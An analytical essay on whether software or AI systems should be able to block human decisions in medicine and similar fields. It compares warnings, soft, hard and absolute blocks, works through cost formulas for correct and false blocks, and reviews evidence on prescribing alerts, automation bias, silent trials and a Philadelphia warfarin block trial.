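# Should AI systems be able to veto human decisions in medicine, finance and infrastructure?

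## What a machine veto is, and how it differs from machine rule

A machine veto is a system's power to stop a human decision from taking effect, without the power to choose what happens instead. Hospital software has this power when it blocks a dangerous prescription, and so does an exchange's software when it rejects a trader's order. Most of these systems apply fixed rules that people wrote. Systems that learn from data could hold the same power over doctors, traders and the operators of power stations or railways. Some people regard such a veto as a necessary safeguard against human error, while others think it gives authority to something that cannot be held accountable for how it is used.

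*Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, a 2013 column from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that works to prevent medication errors, describes the death of a leukaemia patient with a fungal lung infection. The physician ordered 375 mg a day of conventional amphotericin B, an antifungal drug that also comes in lipid-based forms. For this 75 kg patient, that was 5 mg per kilogram, which suits one of the lipid-based forms but exceeds the conventional drug's maximum of 1.5 mg per kilogram, or 112.5 mg. An on-screen message prompted the physician to check the dose against the limit, but it disappeared when the physician pressed Enter. The pharmacist thought the order was for the lipid-based product, and the nurse did not know that the doses differed. Within three hours of receiving the drug, the patient went into cardiac arrest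 and died. ISMP proposed that ordering software should refuse any order for the conventional drug above 1.5 mg per kilogram, so that the physician would have to reconsider.

### Warnings and blocks

The possible designs differ in who can still make a decision take effect after the system has reacted. The message in the amphotericin case was a warning, because the order went ahead unless the physician withdrew it. A soft block holds the order until the physician does something more, such as typing a reason, but the physician alone can still release it. Under a hard block, the physician cannot release the order, but someone else, perhaps a senior pharmacist, may be able to. An override is any human act that lets a blocked decision go ahead. An absolute block is a hard block that nobody can override at the time, so the hospital would have to change the rule or remove the software to get past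 it.

Published sources use these terms more loosely. ISMP's "soft stop" demands little or nothing of the user, so many soft stops are really warnings. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, uses "hard-stop" for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which by the test above may be only a soft block. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses the term both for actions that the user cannot take at all and for actions that need a third party's override. The difference matters when a patient is a genuine exception, because a hard block lets the doctor ask someone for an override and an absolute block does not. A compulsory call to the pharmacy, which ISMP calls a "nearly hard stop", is a soft block if the doctor may proceed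 after the conversation and a hard block if the pharmacist has to agree.

How much the strength of a block matters depends on how people respond to something weaker. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked this out for a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind. The car's computer can sound a warning. It can stiffen the steering wheel, so that the driver has to push harder ("soft protection"), or it can ignore the steering altogether for a while ("hard protection"). Nobody can release the wheel in that moment, so hard protection is an absolute block. Let *d* be the probability that the computer detects the lane change and *u* the probability that it recognises the danger, and suppose that the two checks fail independently. Let *w* and *s* be the probabilities that the driver gives up the manoeuvre on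 hearing the warning or on feeling the stiff wheel. The chance of preventing the accident is then:

- with a warning, *d* × *u* × *w*
- with soft protection, *d* × *u* × *s*
- with hard protection, *d* × *u*

Hard protection never does worse than the warning, because neither *w* nor *s* can exceed 1. With invented figures of 0.95 for both *d* and *u* and 0.7 for *w*, the warning prevents 63 per cent of the accidents and hard protection prevents 90 per cent.

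The computer will also react to some safe lane changes. If *f* is the chance that it mistakes a safe lane for a dangerous one, it intervenes wrongly with probability *d* × *f* under any of the three measures, but the consequences differ. A needless warning annoys the driver, and a stiff wheel takes some effort to turn. Hard protection produces a false block, meaning a block on a sound decision, that the driver cannot override.

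### The power to prevent and the power to enact

Defenders of machine vetoes often describe them as a constraint on human decisions, not a form of rule over them. The distinction goes back to Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), whose chapter on the constitution of England (Book XI, chapter 6) separates a power to enact ("resolving", in the English translation) from a power to prevent ("rejecting"). The power to enact covers giving orders on one's own authority and amending the orders of others, while the power to prevent, which the tribunes of ancient Rome held, covers only annulling what someone else has resolved.

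Amending a decision counts as enacting one. Software that rejects the 375 mg order uses a power to prevent, but if it cuts the order to 112.5 mg and sends it to the pharmacy, it has written a prescription, possibly a safer one, that no doctor decided on. Montesquieu also remarked that when the holder of a veto approves something, he only declares that he will not use his veto. Likewise, letting an order through means only that the software did not veto it. ISMP states explicitly that a catastrophic-dose limit is meant to catch massive overdoses, not to ensure that the dose is right.

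Montesquieu wanted the king to have the power to prevent legislation, but thought liberty would be lost if he could also enact it. On this view, a party can be given the power to block without being trusted to govern, which makes a veto attractive for machines. The argument applies only in part, however, because Montesquieu was describing a veto over legislation, which can usually wait. He thought executive decisions mostly had to be made at once, so he opposed letting anyone block them and wrote that the tribunes had done "infinite mischief" by doing so. Drug orders, trades and turns of a steering wheel are executive acts in his sense. Inagaki (2018) imagines a petrol tanker that brakes suddenly, too close for the driver behind to stop. The driver tries to swerve, but the computer has locked the steering because another car is coming up in the next lane, and the driver's car continues towards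 the tanker. The computer may be right about the other car and still have blocked the better of two bad choices. A power to block can also shape what people propose, so the line between preventing and enacting may be less clear in practice than in theory.

Writers on AI also use the word "veto" for other things, most often for a human veto over a machine. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the software rank households and build a queue for review, but only a person can reject anyone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) would give institutions a binding veto over uses of AI, modeled on export controls and the boards that review research on human subjects. These human vetoes are relevant to the machine veto mainly because of a danger described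 in *The Veto Variable* (2026), that a veto may remain on paper when nobody can ever exercise it. The power to override a machine's block can become unusable in the same way. If the only pharmacist who may release an order is unreachable at night, the block is absolute for the doctor on the night shift, even if the manual says it can be overridden.

A machine that acts or issues commands differs from one that holds a veto, because it has the power to enact. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the locked steering wheel, which is a veto, with automatic brakes, which a computer applies when the driver has failed to. Constitutional theory would treat the veto as the milder power, but drivers seem to resent it more. In their simulator experiments, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented accidents that warnings did not.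 The simulated computer made no mistakes, so false blocks cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people are more willing to let a machine do what they have failed to do than to let it forbid what they want to do.

An AI assistant that declines to help is not vetoing a decision. A doctor whose assistant will not calculate a dose can work it out by hand or ask a colleague, and then enter the order as usual. The ordering software can veto the order because every order has to pass through it. A refusal to help can also become a block if there is no other way to get the task done. The review *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of hospitals that had removed a certain test from the ordering menu. This merely makes the test harder to order if the laboratory still accepts paper forms,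 but it blocks the test if the laboratory accepts only electronic orders. The doctor then sees no message and has nothing to override.

### Fixed rules and learned estimates

The trigger is the condition that makes a system block a decision. ISMP's proposal for amphotericin B is a fixed rule based on the drug and the dose per kilogram. *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* describes another fixed rule. Methotrexate treats cancer, but patients with diseases such as arthritis take it once a week, and a daily dose can kill them. The rule therefore blocks every daily order for the oral drug until someone verifies that the patient has cancer. A doctor can tell whether a rule like this will block an order before entering it. The doctor also knows how to dispute a block, by showing that the weight on file is wrong, that the patient does have cancer, or that the limit itself is too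 strict.

A learned trigger replaces the written condition with an estimate. Engineers train a model on the records of past patients, and the model estimates the risk of serious harm from the details of the present case (drug, dose, age, kidney function, other medicines and perhaps hundreds more entries). The system blocks the order if the estimate exceeds a threshold, say 0.2. People choose the threshold, but which orders exceed it depends on what the model learned in training, not on a written rule. The doctor therefore cannot work out beforehand whether an order will go through, and an order that passed on Monday may fail on Tuesday because one laboratory value has changed or because the engineers have retrained the model. The block is also harder to contest. Anyone with a set of scales can challenge a recorded weight of 75 kg, but to challenge a risk estimate of 0.23 the doctor would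 have to show that the model is wrong about patients like this one, which takes data that few doctors have.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, draw a similar contrast between simple rule-based systems, whose if-then logic anyone can state, and deep-learning models, which are much harder to explain. They mention a partial remedy, the "local" explanation, which gives the basis for a single decision without accounting for the whole model. A doctor might learn from one that kidney function counted most heavily against the order, but not whether it should have.

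Fixed rules can also confuse people. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* reports that some clinicians did not understand the formulas behind the alerts, and others expected an alert that never came. A hospital can largely fix this by publishing its rules, but publishing a model's parameters would help almost no one at a bedside.

Estimates still have advantages. A model may detect a dangerous combination that no committee thought to write down, and a single limit does not suit everyone. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that one threshold could satisfy drivers of differing skill. Some triggers have to be estimates. For example, to stop a lane change in time, a computer must infer what the driver intends, perhaps from how often the driver glances at the side mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan accept that errors in inferring intentions so early may not be negligible,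 and add that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. The definitions of soft, hard and absolute blocks also apply to learned triggers, since they depend only on who can override the block. But a good record for a fixed dose limit is not evidence that a model's blocks will be sound.

### The two positions

ISMP holds that, for some decisions, hospitals have no excuse for not installing a block. People keep making the same errors despite repeated warnings. ISMP had written about confusion between the forms of amphotericin B in more than 25 newsletters, and about daily methotrexate in more than 50. It counted 25 deaths in its study of four years of methotrexate errors. In the amphotericin case, a physician, a pharmacist, a nurse and an on-screen warning all failed to stop an order that a simple calculation would have caught. A short delay matters very little compared with a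 fatal overdose. Some clinicians object that software should not take over their responsibility for patients. ISMP replies that clinicians fail in that responsibility when they could install a simple block against a known danger and do not. Inagaki and Sheridan add that when an accident left no time to react, it may be unwise to hold the operator responsible just because the operator had all the authority.

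Liu and Xu take the opposite view, that a block removes authority which has to stay with people. Their standard is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, which requires that people can understand a system's decisions, intervene in them and account for the outcome. They argue that in high-risk work AI should only support humans, who make the final decision, and that a design that blocks human decisions from taking effect undermines the core of human control. The argument rests on responsibility. People are answerable for a decision if they are obliged, and able, to give reasons for it and bear its consequences. A doctor whose order the software has rejected cannot fully answer for what happens next, because the doctor decided otherwise. The software has no licence to lose and cannot answer to a court or a patient's family. If its trigger was learned from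 data, even the hospital may be unable to give the reason for the block. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of wrong blocks but would not solve this problem.

Both sides overstate their case. ISMP picked errors that a block would have prevented, so its list cannot include patients whom a block would harm by delaying treatment. Investigators ended a trial of one block on warfarin orders early because of this danger. Liu and Xu consider a diagnostic tool that overrules a physician who corrects its conclusion, which is quite different from a dose limit that a hospital's pharmacists chose and can defend. Their account allows such a limit. Following the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, they ask that a system's behaviour trace back to at least one person, possibly a designer, who understands what the system can do and how others might reasonably judge that person's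 part in it. A published dose limit can meet this condition, but a learned trigger meets it only if somebody understands the model well enough.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose control counts, the bedside doctor's or that of the committee that set the limit months earlier. It is sharpest over hard and absolute blocks. A soft block gives Liu and Xu most of what they ask for, because the doctor can override it by insisting. ISMP worries that people who can override a block will do so without stopping to think.

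## The trigger: when blocking prevents more harm than it causes

ISMP weighs a short delay against a fatal overdose, which is an easy comparison for a single order. But a trigger applies to every order the software checks, and one that stops an overdose may also stop hundreds of sound orders. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how often it stops each kind of order, how harmful the overdoses would have been, and how much harm the delays cause.

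### Counting correct and false blocks

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are harmful, *s* the share of these that the system catches, and *f* the share of sound decisions that it blocks. (This *s* is unrelated to the one in the steering example.) Let *H* be the average harm that a correct block averts and *C* the average cost of a false block. The value of an absolute block, per decision, is then:

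*p* × *s* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

As an invented example, suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, 1 per cent of them harmful, and the software blocks 90 per cent of the harmful orders and 5 per cent of the sound ones. It then blocks 90 harmful orders and 495 sound ones. Because sound orders outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, only about 15 per cent of its blocks are correct, even though it judges more than nine orders in ten correctly. The total value is 90*H* − 495*C*, where *H* is the harm prevented by a correct block and *C* is the harm caused by a wrong one, so blocking prevents more harm than it causes only if *H* is more than 5.5 times *C*.

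Both *H* and *C* are easy to misjudge. *H* is an average over the harmful orders the software catches, so it is much smaller than the harm of a death if most of those orders would have done little damage or a nurse would have noticed them anyway. *C* depends on the consequences of a false block, which may leave a patient untreated if the block is absolute and can be catastrophic in a cockpit or a reactor. ISMP's comparison of a short delay with a death therefore suits a block that someone can quickly override. A fair assessment of an absolute block compares the patient who would have had an overdose with the patients who go untreated.

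The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a learned trigger. If a model puts the probability that an order is harmful at *q*, blocking the order prevents an average of *q* × *H* in harm and causes an average of (1 − *q*) × *C*. Blocking is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds *C* / (*H* + *C*). The threshold should therefore be 0.2 when *H* is four times *C*, and 0.01 when *H* is 99 times *C*. This holds only if the model's estimates are accurate, so that one in five orders with an estimate of 0.2 is harmful. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding, at least implicitly, how many false blocks are acceptable to prevent one harm.

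### Adding a person who can override

Suppose a pharmacist can override the block, and wrongly overrides 20 per cent of the 90 correct blocks but rightly overrides 90 per cent of the 495 false ones. That leaves 72 correct blocks and 49.5 false ones, so the value becomes 72*H* − 49.5*C*. This is positive when *H* exceeds about 0.7*C*, a much lower threshold than the 5.5*C* required without overrides.

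An absolute block prevents 18 more harmful orders than the overridable one but causes 445.5 more false blocks, so it is the better of the two only if *H* is more than about 25 times *C*. The overridable block is best when *H* is between 0.7 and 25 times *C*, and having no block is best when *H* is less than 0.7 times *C*.

Overrides also take time. If the delay from each one causes 0.1*C* of harm, the 463.5 overrides add about 46*C*, and the limits change from 0.7 and 25 to about 1.3 and 22. The pharmacist's error rates matter more than this delay, as the table shows for the same 10,000 orders.

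| Correct blocks wrongly overridden | False blocks rightly overridden | Overridable block is best when *H*/*C* is between | The same, with a delay cost of 0.1*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.7 and 25 | 1.3 and 22 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.6 and 99 | 1.1 and 89 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.9 and 55 | 3.2 and 49 |
| 80% | 95% | 1.4 and 6.5 | 4.4 and 5.8 |
| 50% | 50% | never | never |

If *a* is the share of correct blocks that the pharmacist overrides and *b* the share of false ones, the limits without delay are 5.5 × (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) and 5.5 × *b*/*a*. The lower limit stays below the upper one as long as *b* is greater than *a*, so the pharmacist only has to override false blocks at a slightly higher rate than correct ones. A pharmacist who overrides nearly every block, as in the fourth row, still meets this condition, but once delay is counted, there is hardly any range left in which the overridable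 block is worth having. This is the case that worries ISMP, and its preference for stronger blocks is right here whenever *H* is more than about six times *C*.

### What prescribing alerts achieve

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 15 per cent in the example. An absolute block prevents more harm than it causes if *H*/*C* is greater than the number of false blocks for each correct one. The ratio must therefore be above 4 if the predictive value is 20 per cent, and above 1.5 if it is 40 per cent.

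*Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, a review of 17 studies of prescribing alerts published between 1998 and 2015, puts most predictive values (the share of alerts that are correct) between 20 and 40 per cent. That range seems high, since at least six of the studies it lists found only values below 15 per cent. The rarity of a danger strongly affects the predictive value. One alert detected 87 per cent of cases of a dangerous fall in platelets caused by heparin, a blood thinner, and gave no alert for 87 per cent of patients without the condition, yet only 2.3 per cent of its alerts were correct. By the review's formula, roughly one patient in 300 had the condition. Alerts that used more information about the patient did better. In one hospital, 17 per cent of the more advanced alerts were correct, compared with 5.8 per cent of basic ones.

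*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study that comes very close to the worked example, examined a rule-based system at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, which the hospital had already adjusted to reduce needless alerts. Pairs of pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had graded as severe. They judged 535 to be correct in content but only 105, or 16 per cent of the total, to matter for the patient. For example, the software correctly warned that two drugs together can raise potassium, but did so for patients whose potassium was normal. The most common errors behind the pharmacists' interventions had done no harm, which is a reason not to set *H* at the value of a life.

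The definition of a correct alert can change the answer. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, tested software that combines written rules with a learned model to check orders for blood thinners in Korean hospitals. Errors made up 1.1 per cent of the 75,200 past orders used to build it, close to the 1 per cent assumed above. In the first hospital's test, the software raised 88 alerts on 466 orders. Reviewers called 89 per cent of the alerts clinically relevant, meaning that a pharmacist ought to look at the order, but only 12 of the orders (14 per cent of the alerts) needed a pharmacist to intervene. The 89 per cent figure may justify a warning, but a block has to be judged by the 14 per cent figure, because an order that merely deserves a look is usually sound. By that standard, an absolute block would prevent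 more harm than it causes only if *H* were more than 6.3 times *C*. The software caught all 12 errors, but 12 cases are too few to show that it would seldom miss one.

Learned triggers have sometimes done better. The review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* describes a model for spotting unusual orders. Its alerts were correct 35 per cent of the time, but it found only 26 per cent of the orders it was looking for. A system that combined rules and learning gave correct alerts 73 per cent of the time and found 81 per cent of the errors, while cutting monthly alerts from 1,613 to 158. These studies used different drugs and different definitions of a correct alert, so the figures do not show that learning works better than written rules in general.

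These systems all gave alerts, and a hospital would not block every order that triggered one. It can choose a narrow trigger that misses many harmful orders but hardly ever stops a sound one, as ISMP proposes for catastrophic doses. Suppose such a rule catches only 30 per cent of the harmful orders and blocks 0.1 per cent of the sound ones. Among the 10,000 orders, it blocks 30 harmful ones and about 10 sound ones, so it does more good than harm if *H* exceeds a third of *C*. If *H* is 5*C*, this rule has a net benefit of about 140*C*, while the trigger that catches 90 per cent has a net loss of 45*C*. Low predictive values for ordinary alerts are therefore a strong argument against blocking on all of them, but a weak one against dose limits as extreme as ISMP's.

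### Two approvals and shared errors

Adding a machine veto means a decision needs two approvals. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project has to pass every judge, as when a doctor's decision must also pass an AI with an absolute veto. Suppose each judge approves 80 per cent of good projects and 25 per cent of bad ones. If two judges err independently, both approve only 6.25 per cent of the bad projects, but also only 64 per cent of the good ones. The second approval stops three-quarters of the bad projects that one judge would have let through, but raises the share of good projects rejected from 20 to 36 per cent.

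The gain is smaller if the judges make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds a common factor to Sah and Stiglitz's model, so that whatever misleads one judge tends to mislead the other. With a correlation of 0.6 between their underlying assessments, the two judges above would both approve about 13 per cent of the bad projects, twice as many as independent judges would. They would also lose about 30 per cent of the good projects, which is fewer than independent judges would lose. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair behaves like a single judge, and the second approval stops almost no further projects, good or bad.

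This correlation affects *s* in the formula for a block. The share that matters is how many of the harmful decisions people actually make the machine catches, which may be lower than the share it catches in a test on assorted cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example of 1,000 diagnoses. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. The model is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, or 84 per cent, rather than the 93 per cent its overall accuracy would suggest. This loss is modest, but it would be far greater if all 75 of the model's errors fell among the clinician's 95. The model would then be just as accurate overall but would catch only 20 of the clinician's errors.

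Errors tend to coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986, in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Breast screening shows a similar pattern. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read each mammogram first and a person read it second. The person missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them, so a veto could have helped with at most the other 13.

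Models' errors seem to resemble each other more than they resemble people's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), human raters and a language model were about equally accurate on a set of AI-safety questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. Li and Hai collected judgements from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code, and found that repeated runs of one model were so alike that a majority vote of three was hardly better than a single run. A hospital whose doctors draft orders with a language model would therefore gain little by letting the same model veto them. Telling the model to think differently doesn't reliably help. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of several such instructions on forecasting questions, and the model's errors remained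 positively correlated with people's in almost every case.

A system with a veto also sees the person's decision before making its own, which can sway its judgement. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of 58 cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first. A fixed dose limit does not have this problem. If the trigger uses a language model, its designers could have the model assess the patient before it sees the order.

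Measuring how much a tool's errors overlap with a clinician's takes a great deal of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if it and the clinician are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance, with enough cases to be confident of the result. At the error rates in their example, even a tool and clinician whose errors were independent would pass in only 3 per cent of audits of 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits of 20,000.

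### The missing outcomes of blocked decisions

If software lets a harmful order through and the patient falls ill, the hospital can trace the harm to the order. But if it blocks an order and nobody overrides the block, the patient never receives the drug and nobody learns what it would have done, so a false block looks just like a correct one. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, which *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) defines as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. Because the committee in charge of the trigger hears about missed overdoses but mostly not about false blocks, it may well make the trigger stricter year after year without noticing the harm from false blocks.

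A learned trigger can perpetuate the problem. If the system always blocks a certain kind of order, its engineers get no new outcomes for that kind when they retrain the model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model can then only extrapolate from other cases, and may do so wrongly. A fixed rule also yields no outcomes for the orders it blocks, but pharmacists can at least reconsider its limit using studies done elsewhere.

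Overrides reveal what happens when some blocked decisions go ahead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on bail, where courts learn whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases him. Because courts assigned cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random, researchers could use the lenient judges' releases to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released similar defendants. A hospital could do the same if pharmacists could override blocks and the rota determined whether a strict or lenient pharmacist reviewed each order. Simply counting what happens after overrides would mislead, because a pharmacist may release an order based on something that isn't in the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this hidden knowledge as a further obstacle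 to comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. A hospital could also release a few blocked orders at random, but this would be indefensible for a suspected fatal overdose.

Silent running partly avoids this danger. The system records which decisions it would have blocked, without alerting anyone or intervening, while the hospital's existing checks continue as before. Reviewers can then check what happened to the patients and count how many of the would-be blocks were false. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting an obstructed urinary tract in infants with swollen kidneys. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks an affected infant above an unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running, which is no better than a coin toss. The developers found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed.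 After corrections, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. If the first version had been given a veto, its blocks would have been worthless, and the missing outcomes of the blocked decisions would have made this hard to discover.

This method measures *f*, and it also measures *s* if reviewers examine the orders that the system would have allowed. That takes so much work that Jeong and colleagues, who had at least two pharmacists judge every order, limited each test to between one and five days. At the rates in the worked example, 1,000 orders would yield about 9 correct blocks and 50 false ones, enough for a rough estimate of *f* but not of *s*. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, also found that silent trials vary widely in method and that no standard for them exists.

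Silent running cannot measure how people respond to a block. Nobody waits for an override, so it does not measure the harm caused by delay or the pharmacist's error rates. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a hospital trust hid the software's findings from its radiologists, partly to prevent them from coming to rely on the software, so it could not learn whether they would have.

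### Whether people take less care

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but doctors may check their orders less carefully once they know that software will stop the worst ones. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this with 120 medical students in Australia. Each student prescribed for nine imaginary patients, and each case listed one clearly dangerous drug. Some cases came with no alerts, some with a correct alert about the dangerous drug, and the rest with only a false alert about a safe drug. Students had to enter a reason to prescribe a drug after an alert, so the alerts worked as soft blocks.

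The students missed the dangerous drug in 49 per cent of cases without alerts and in 8 per cent of those with correct alerts. When the system failed, they missed it in 78 per cent. False alerts led them to leave out the safe drug in 64 per cent of cases. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the on-screen drug reference.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous drugs a system must flag to make up for the lost care. The students miss 8.3 per cent of the dangerous drugs it flags and 77.8 per cent of those it doesn't. Without alerts they miss 49.1 per cent, so on average they do better with the system if it flags more than about 41 per cent. If it flags 90 per cent, they would miss only about 15 per cent, so a good trigger is worth having even if it makes people less careful. A trigger that covers only a few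 of the possible errors might do more harm than good. At Erlangen, the software prompted only 86 of the pharmacists' 244 interventions, or 35 per cent, although the hospital had switched off 12 of the software's 19 types of check.

The estimate probably overstates the danger for a narrow dose limit. The cases with a failed alert also contained a false alert, which may have distracted the students from the dangerous drug, so lack of care may explain only part of the rise from 49 to 78 per cent. The students also didn't know which errors the system checked for. A doctor who knows that the software blocks massive overdoses of one drug has no reason to rely on it to catch allergies. It is harder to know what a learned trigger will catch, and *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI in pharmacies, warns that staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that an order is correct.

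Experience and training may not fully protect people from relying too much on software. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* recognised that this could happen to them. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them wrong advice, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. That trial tested recommendations, and Lyell and colleagues tested alerts that the students could override. Neither study tested a hard block, which might make people more careless because it seems final, or more careful because they would have to ask someone else for permission when an order is blocked.

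## Warnings, second looks and hard blocks in medicine

Two Philadelphia hospitals have tested something close to a hard block on real prescriptions, using a fixed rule about two drugs. Researchers in Germany and Kenya have tried machine-learning systems on real patients, but their software only prompts the clinician to look again, and the clinician decides.

### From entry to override

A doctor who prescribes electronically chooses a drug and enters the dose, route and duration. The software may already have filled in some of these details. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, some ordering systems there preset the amount to 3, 5 or 7 days' supply, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*. The doctor can enter a different amount, but may leave the preset unchanged when in a hurry.

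When a doctor submits an order, the software compares it with the patient's record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual checks: whether the dose is in range, the drug interacts with another one, it is appropriate given the patient's allergies, illnesses and laboratory results, and someone has already ordered it. Each check is triggered separately, so one order can produce several messages.

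A passive alert appears on the screen and needs no response, while an interruptive alert holds up the work until the doctor responds. The doctor can withdraw the order, change it or stop the other drug involved. To keep the original order, the doctor may have to give a reason or, under a hard block, call someone else. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* mentions a pharmacist or medical specialist.

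The order then goes to a pharmacist, who reviews it and dispenses the drug, and to a nurse, who gives it. Either may still question the order. The advantage of a block is that it comes earlier, while the doctor is still at the screen with the patient in mind.

### The warfarin trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned any clinician who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went on doing so. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the university, and his colleagues tested whether a block would work better, and published the results in 2010. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals either to the block or to the usual phone call. (A later brief by Strom and Schinnar (2011), *Evaluating Health Information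 Technology’s Clinical Effects*, puts the number at 1,971, nearly all of them resident physicians.)

The on-screen message called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic could stop the antibiotic, and the warfarin order would go through. The message offered no urgent exception for warfarin, although a clinician could still have phoned the pharmacy. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic had to call the pharmacy for instructions. Clinicians could also bypass the pharmacist by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, but they did this only seven times. The measure was a soft block for that one purpose, and for other uses its strength depended on whether the pharmacist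 could refuse.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. In the group with the block, the desired response followed 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent). In the other group, the software recorded 148 orders that would have set off the alert, and the desired response followed 20 of them (13.5 per cent). The share who reordered fell by about half, from 86.5 per cent without the block to 42.8 per cent with it. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the block as 88 per cent less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

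According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, its ethics board at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that it would be wrong to withhold it from half the clinicians. The board later approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended effects. They found four: one patient received the antibiotic three days late, a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment, and two others received warfarin one day and three days late. The board stopped the trial in February 2007, about six months into a planned seven.

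The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reports that nobody was harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". Both statements can be true only if going without a necessary drug counts as a harm even when nothing worse follows.

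### Why both sides can cite it

The trial provides much of the evidence ISMP needs. A phone call from a pharmacist is a stronger warning than a message that someone can dismiss by pressing Enter, yet the block produced the desired response about four times as often as the call. It is known to have delayed treatment for four patients, with no documented injury. Opponents find the same result alarming because those four patients went without necessary drugs within six months, when only 52 patients had set off the alert. This happened even though experts had picked an interaction that Strom considered one of the very few proven to matter, and had written exceptions into the block. The hospital might never have noticed the delays without its monthly search.

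The measure of success makes the block look better than it was. The researchers counted it as a success when a clinician wrongly gave up on a necessary drug, so some of the delays may be among the 111 successes. The 10-minute limit may also have favoured the block, because a pharmacist's call could have changed the order after that.

More importantly, the trial did not establish how much bleeding the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar accept that its benefits may not have outweighed its harms. Clinicians gave up 111 of the 194 orders. At the other group's rate, they would have given up about 26, so by a rough calculation the block accounts for about 85. With nearly four alerts per patient, those 85 orders represent perhaps 23 patients. The block also caused four delays, so it did more good than harm if sparing a patient the combination prevented, on average, more than about a sixth of the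 harm that a delay caused. That threshold seems low, but the sizes of both harms are unknown, and one death from a delayed drug would change the result.

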